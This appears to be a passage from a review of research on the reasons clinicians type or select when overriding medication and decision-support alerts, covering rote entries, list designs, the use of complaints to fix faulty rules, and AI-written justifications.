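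Doctors had little else to report, because the alert appeared as soon as they opened the patient's chart. One typed "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Samal and colleagues think the most common reasons show that doctors had read the recommendation and had good grounds to delay a decision. That is plausible, but a doctor could also select those reasons without reading the recommendation. The only way to tell would be to check whether the doctor later repeated the measurement or reviewed the chart.

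### Reasons that colleagues can see

Clinicians might write better reasons if they expect colleagues to read them. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (Brown et al., 2022) analysed 560 reasons from 50 primary care clinicians in Chicago. The clinicians were responding to accountable justification prompts about opioids, risky drugs for older patients or unnecessary tests. As in the antibiotic trial, the patient's record showed either the clinician's reason or a note that they had given none.

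Clinicians wrote a reason in 64.2% of cases and accepted the "no justification" line in the rest, even though colleagues could see it.

The reasons averaged 28.7 characters, about the length of "has tried 4 other therapies". They fell into three main groups:

- **A diagnosis or symptom**, from "anxiety" to a note that an older man had bone pain and a previous high PSA result that nobody had investigated.
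- **Details of the case**, such as a short course of treatment or other drugs that had failed. This group also included generic phrases, most often a version of "benefits outweigh risk".
- **A discussion with the patient**, sometimes with a plan to review the treatment and sometimes only the word "discussed".

Three doctors rated how likely each reason was to reflect an appropriate decision, and classed 65% of the reasons as uncertain. They saw only the typed text, not the rest of the patient's record, so an uncertain rating means only that the text didn't give them enough information to judge the decision.

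The three doctors also had to discuss 70% of the reasons because their first scores were far apart or fell into different categories. In the studies that Poly and colleagues examined, reviewers could usually consult the patient's chart and agreed with each other much more often. The scoring methods differed, but the contrast suggests that supervisors who read only the reasons may judge the people who wrote them inconsistently.

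These reasons were still much better than the Saudi entries. Accountability may have helped, but the Chicago clinicians also saw fewer kinds of alert, had volunteered for pilot studies and had no list of reasons to choose from.

### Why a short reason may follow careful thought

Typing takes time that a busy clinician might prefer to spend on the patient, and the full explanation may already be in the record. In the Boston study, clinicians left the explanation blank for 80 of the overrides they had labelled "other". Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of these, most often that the patient had previously received both drugs together.

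This shows that a blank field is weak evidence of a careless decision. The clinicians may not have had that reason in mind, though, because a reviewer who searches a long medical record for a justification will often find one. A short answer is weak evidence of carelessness too, since some of the students who typed only "unnecessary" may have read the suggestion closely.

A short reason can also contain the relevant fact. One Chicago clinician justified an opioid prescription with "5 tabs for acute pain", from which a colleague can infer that the patient is unlikely to be starting long-term treatment. "Benefits outweigh risk" is about as long but doesn't specify the benefits or the risk.

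*Clinicians’ Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing* takes a stricter view. It argues that, for programmes that try to limit unnecessary antibiotics, failing to document an appropriate reason is functionally the same as prescribing inappropriately. This makes sense for an auditor, who can't tell a good decision from a bad one if neither has a documented reason, but the difference matters a great deal to the patient. The paper also acknowledges that prescriptions may appear to lack a diagnosis because documentation is limited.

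The length of a written reason is therefore a poor measure of thought. An organisation that wants to know whether asking for reasons makes people think would learn more by measuring how often they open the relevant evidence and whether they get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

### How reasons become rote

Some prompts produce rote reasons from the first day because of their design. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) compared the lists of override reasons at ten US healthcare organisations, which had between 3 and 100 options. Seven organisations offered reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", often because they used one list for every type of alert. Clinicians chose irrelevant reasons almost 85,000 times, in about 4% of the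 overrides that had a reason.

Wright and colleagues suggest that many users may pick the first item on a list, or any item, to get past the screen. This is a conjecture, because they did not measure whether an option's position affected how often people chose it. A hospital could test it by showing the options in a different order to each user. If the first option remained popular whatever it was, the counts would reflect the order of the list more than the patients' circumstances.

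Some people choose their reasons carefully. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined how intensive care staff used "inaccurate warning", one of six reasons available for overriding an alert. Only 22 of 493 clinicians ever chose it, and the one who chose it most did so for 39% of overrides. The paper takes this as a sign that they chose it deliberately, which seems reasonable, although they could still have chosen other reasons by default.

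Irrelevant alerts make careful answers impractical. In the Saudi hospitals, clinicians treating inpatients saw more than three alerts for every medication they ordered. A doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make a nine-milligram dose of warfarin could trigger several duplicate warnings, none of which needed much thought.

Clinicians at the two hospitals overrode about 4,500 alerts a day. The experiment by Tao and colleagues measured 22 seconds of extra time per suggestion. If each reason took that long, writing reasons for all the overrides would take more than 27 hours of staff time a day. Clinicians who expect most alerts to be irrelevant have good reason to find an entry that works every time, and they may then use it for the rare alert that matters.

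Selecting a coded reason takes so little effort that it may not discourage overrides either. At the two organisations in the ten-site study that required a reason every time, clinicians overrode 93% and 90% of alerts, compared with 65% to 95% at the other eight. This is only a rough comparison because the organisations differed in many other ways.

People may also give a stock answer when a prompt reaches the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that appeared if doctors began checking a patient's medicines before the pharmacist had finished. Doctors who received the kidney disease alert for someone else's patient typed comments such as "Not PCP" (not the primary care physician).

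Finally, people have little reason to write carefully if nobody reads the result. Some clinicians in the ten-site study chose "defer to pharmacist" or "defer to primary physician", but the software did not necessarily pass the message on, so the pharmacist or physician might never have seen it.

These studies combine entries from many users without tracking how each person's wording changes, so they can't show whether people start with thoughtful reasons and gradually switch to stock phrases or use stock phrases from the start. Answering that would require tracking each user's entries for months, measuring how often they repeat a phrase, and comparing this with how well they tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If the phrases became repetitive but the decisions stayed good, the repetition would mainly hurt people who read the reasons.

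### Free text and lists

When people can choose a reason from a list, they rarely type one. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers 6,551 alert overrides at one hospital. Three stock reasons accounted for about 86% of them: the doctor would monitor the patient, the doctor would adjust the dose, or the patient had tolerated the combination before. 13% had no reason entered, and 0.6% had free text.

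Lists do save time, and they reduce the risk of private information ending up in the wrong place. Wright and colleagues did not collect free-text reasons, partly because their earlier work suggested that these entries often contained protected health information and sometimes passwords.

Offering a list can also make reasons look better to a reader. *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compared two designs in a simulation with 20 prescribers, who typed a reason in the original design and chose one from a list in the new design. Prescribers gave significantly more clinically appropriate reasons with the list (a median increase of three) and rated the new design as more efficient.

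The new design also changed when the prompt appeared and how prescribers moved through it, so the list may not explain the whole improvement. Some prescribers found the new design confusing at first, and three thought they could not override the alert. More importantly, the designers had written the options, so a prescriber could give an appropriate reason by selecting a well-worded one, whether or not it was true. In the Boston results, "will monitor as recommended" was an appropriate reason but usually untrue.

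Free text produces more nonsense than a fixed list of reasons, but it lets people report problems that the designer did not foresee. This is a strong argument for keeping a text field for an AI system, whose errors are harder to list in advance than those of a fixed rule. A short list of facts about the case, with room for a comment, would combine the two approaches. "The patient took both drugs last year" would be a better option on that list than "physician clinical judgement", because someone can check it.

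Tailoring the list to the alert may also help. The intensive care paper cites earlier research in which customised options increased appropriate responses by about 12%.

Another remedy is to let users act on their reason immediately. Wright and colleagues recommend that when a clinician promises to monitor a patient, the alert should let them order the test from the same screen. Only one of the ten organisations they studied had done this, and only for a few interactions. The system in the Boston study already let clinicians order follow-up tests when they overrode an alert, but most of those who promised monitoring did not order any. A system could also remind the clinician if no test had followed.

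Making action easier also has risks. The kidney disease alert came with orders already selected, and Samal and colleagues found four cases in which doctors appeared to have prescribed a drug by mistake. One patient noticed an unfamiliar medicine on their visit summary and wrote to the doctor about it.

### Using reasons to correct the system

Reasons that don't justify a decision can still reveal faults in the software. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues investigated this in *Cranky comments* (2018) after a student researcher noticed that some clinicians had typed angry remarks when they overrode alerts. One comment read "you are stupid", and the comments averaged 25 characters.

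The researchers took 120 alert rules that had each received at least ten comments and compared a sample of each rule's comments with its logic and the patients' records. They found that 62 rules were broken and another 13 could be improved. These 75 made up more than a quarter of all the rules that triggered an alert during the study.

One broken alert rule concerned digoxin, a heart drug. The alert should have appeared only if the patient's potassium was low or nobody had measured it in the past 90 days. But it also appeared when the potassium field contained a word instead of a number, and clinicians complained that the patient's level was normal. After staff corrected the rule, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

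These results may overstate how well comments identify bad rules. Aaron and colleagues called a rule broken if it misfired even once. They also did not investigate rules with fewer than ten comments, so those rules might have had as many faults.

The content of the comments was more useful for finding faulty rules than their number. The researchers ranked the rules in several ways and counted how many of the top 20 were faulty, when a random order would have put about 12 there. Ranking by how often clinicians commented found eight. Ranking by the share of each rule's comments with words or punctuation that suggested frustration found 16, and a machine-learning classifier found 17. The comments were so short that the organisation decided staff could read them all, and it began sending staff a daily email with the angriest ones highlighted.

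Sincere complaints can still be wrong. In the intensive care study, reviewers agreed with 40 of the 48 claims that an allergy alert was inaccurate, but with none of the 15 claims about drug interaction alerts. (Several claims could come from the same clinician.) A hospital that removed every alert clinicians called inaccurate would have lost some useful warnings. Reasons are therefore more useful for choosing which alerts to investigate than for deciding which to keep.

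Brown and colleagues suggest two further uses for the reasons clinicians give. Designers can stop an alert from appearing in cases where clinicians often give the same good reason. They could also use the alert to explain why a common bad reason doesn't justify going ahead, for example by stating that years of taking a sedative without trouble don't make it safe for an older patient. However, people who see a list of unacceptable reasons could learn which words to avoid.

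### Reasons written by AI

A user can now ask an AI model to write the reason. None of these studies tested the effects of this, so they can only be inferred. Clinicians made most of the entries before such tools were widely available.

An AI model with access to the file could write a specific, relevant and detailed reason in a few seconds, and a user who never opened the file could submit it. Supervisors would then lose one of their few clues, since an entry like "Gjgfh" shows that the user did not write an explanation. The AI-written reason could also be false, and its detail might make a reader less likely to check it.

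Users who had a model write their reasons would lose most of the benefit of self-explanation. If the same model had made the recommendation, it might repeat its original argument, as some students did when they accepted flawed suggestions. Requiring a reason could still hold users accountable if they expected someone to question them in person, because they would then need to understand what they had submitted.

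AI can help users write a reason without entirely replacing their judgement. A doctor could dictate "kidney function too low" and have the model add the latest test result and its date. That would make the reason more useful to a colleague, if the doctor checked the addition. But the model's addition is itself an AI recommendation, and the doctor could accept it as readily as the original recommendation.

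Researchers could give people AI recommendations, some of which the researchers know are wrong, and randomly assign them to write their own reasons, edit an AI draft or give no reason. Comparing how well each group told right recommendations from wrong ones would show whether the benefit of giving reasons depends on doing the writing. Asking participants afterwards to explain a few decisions without the text in front of them would show whether they had understood the reasons they submitted.
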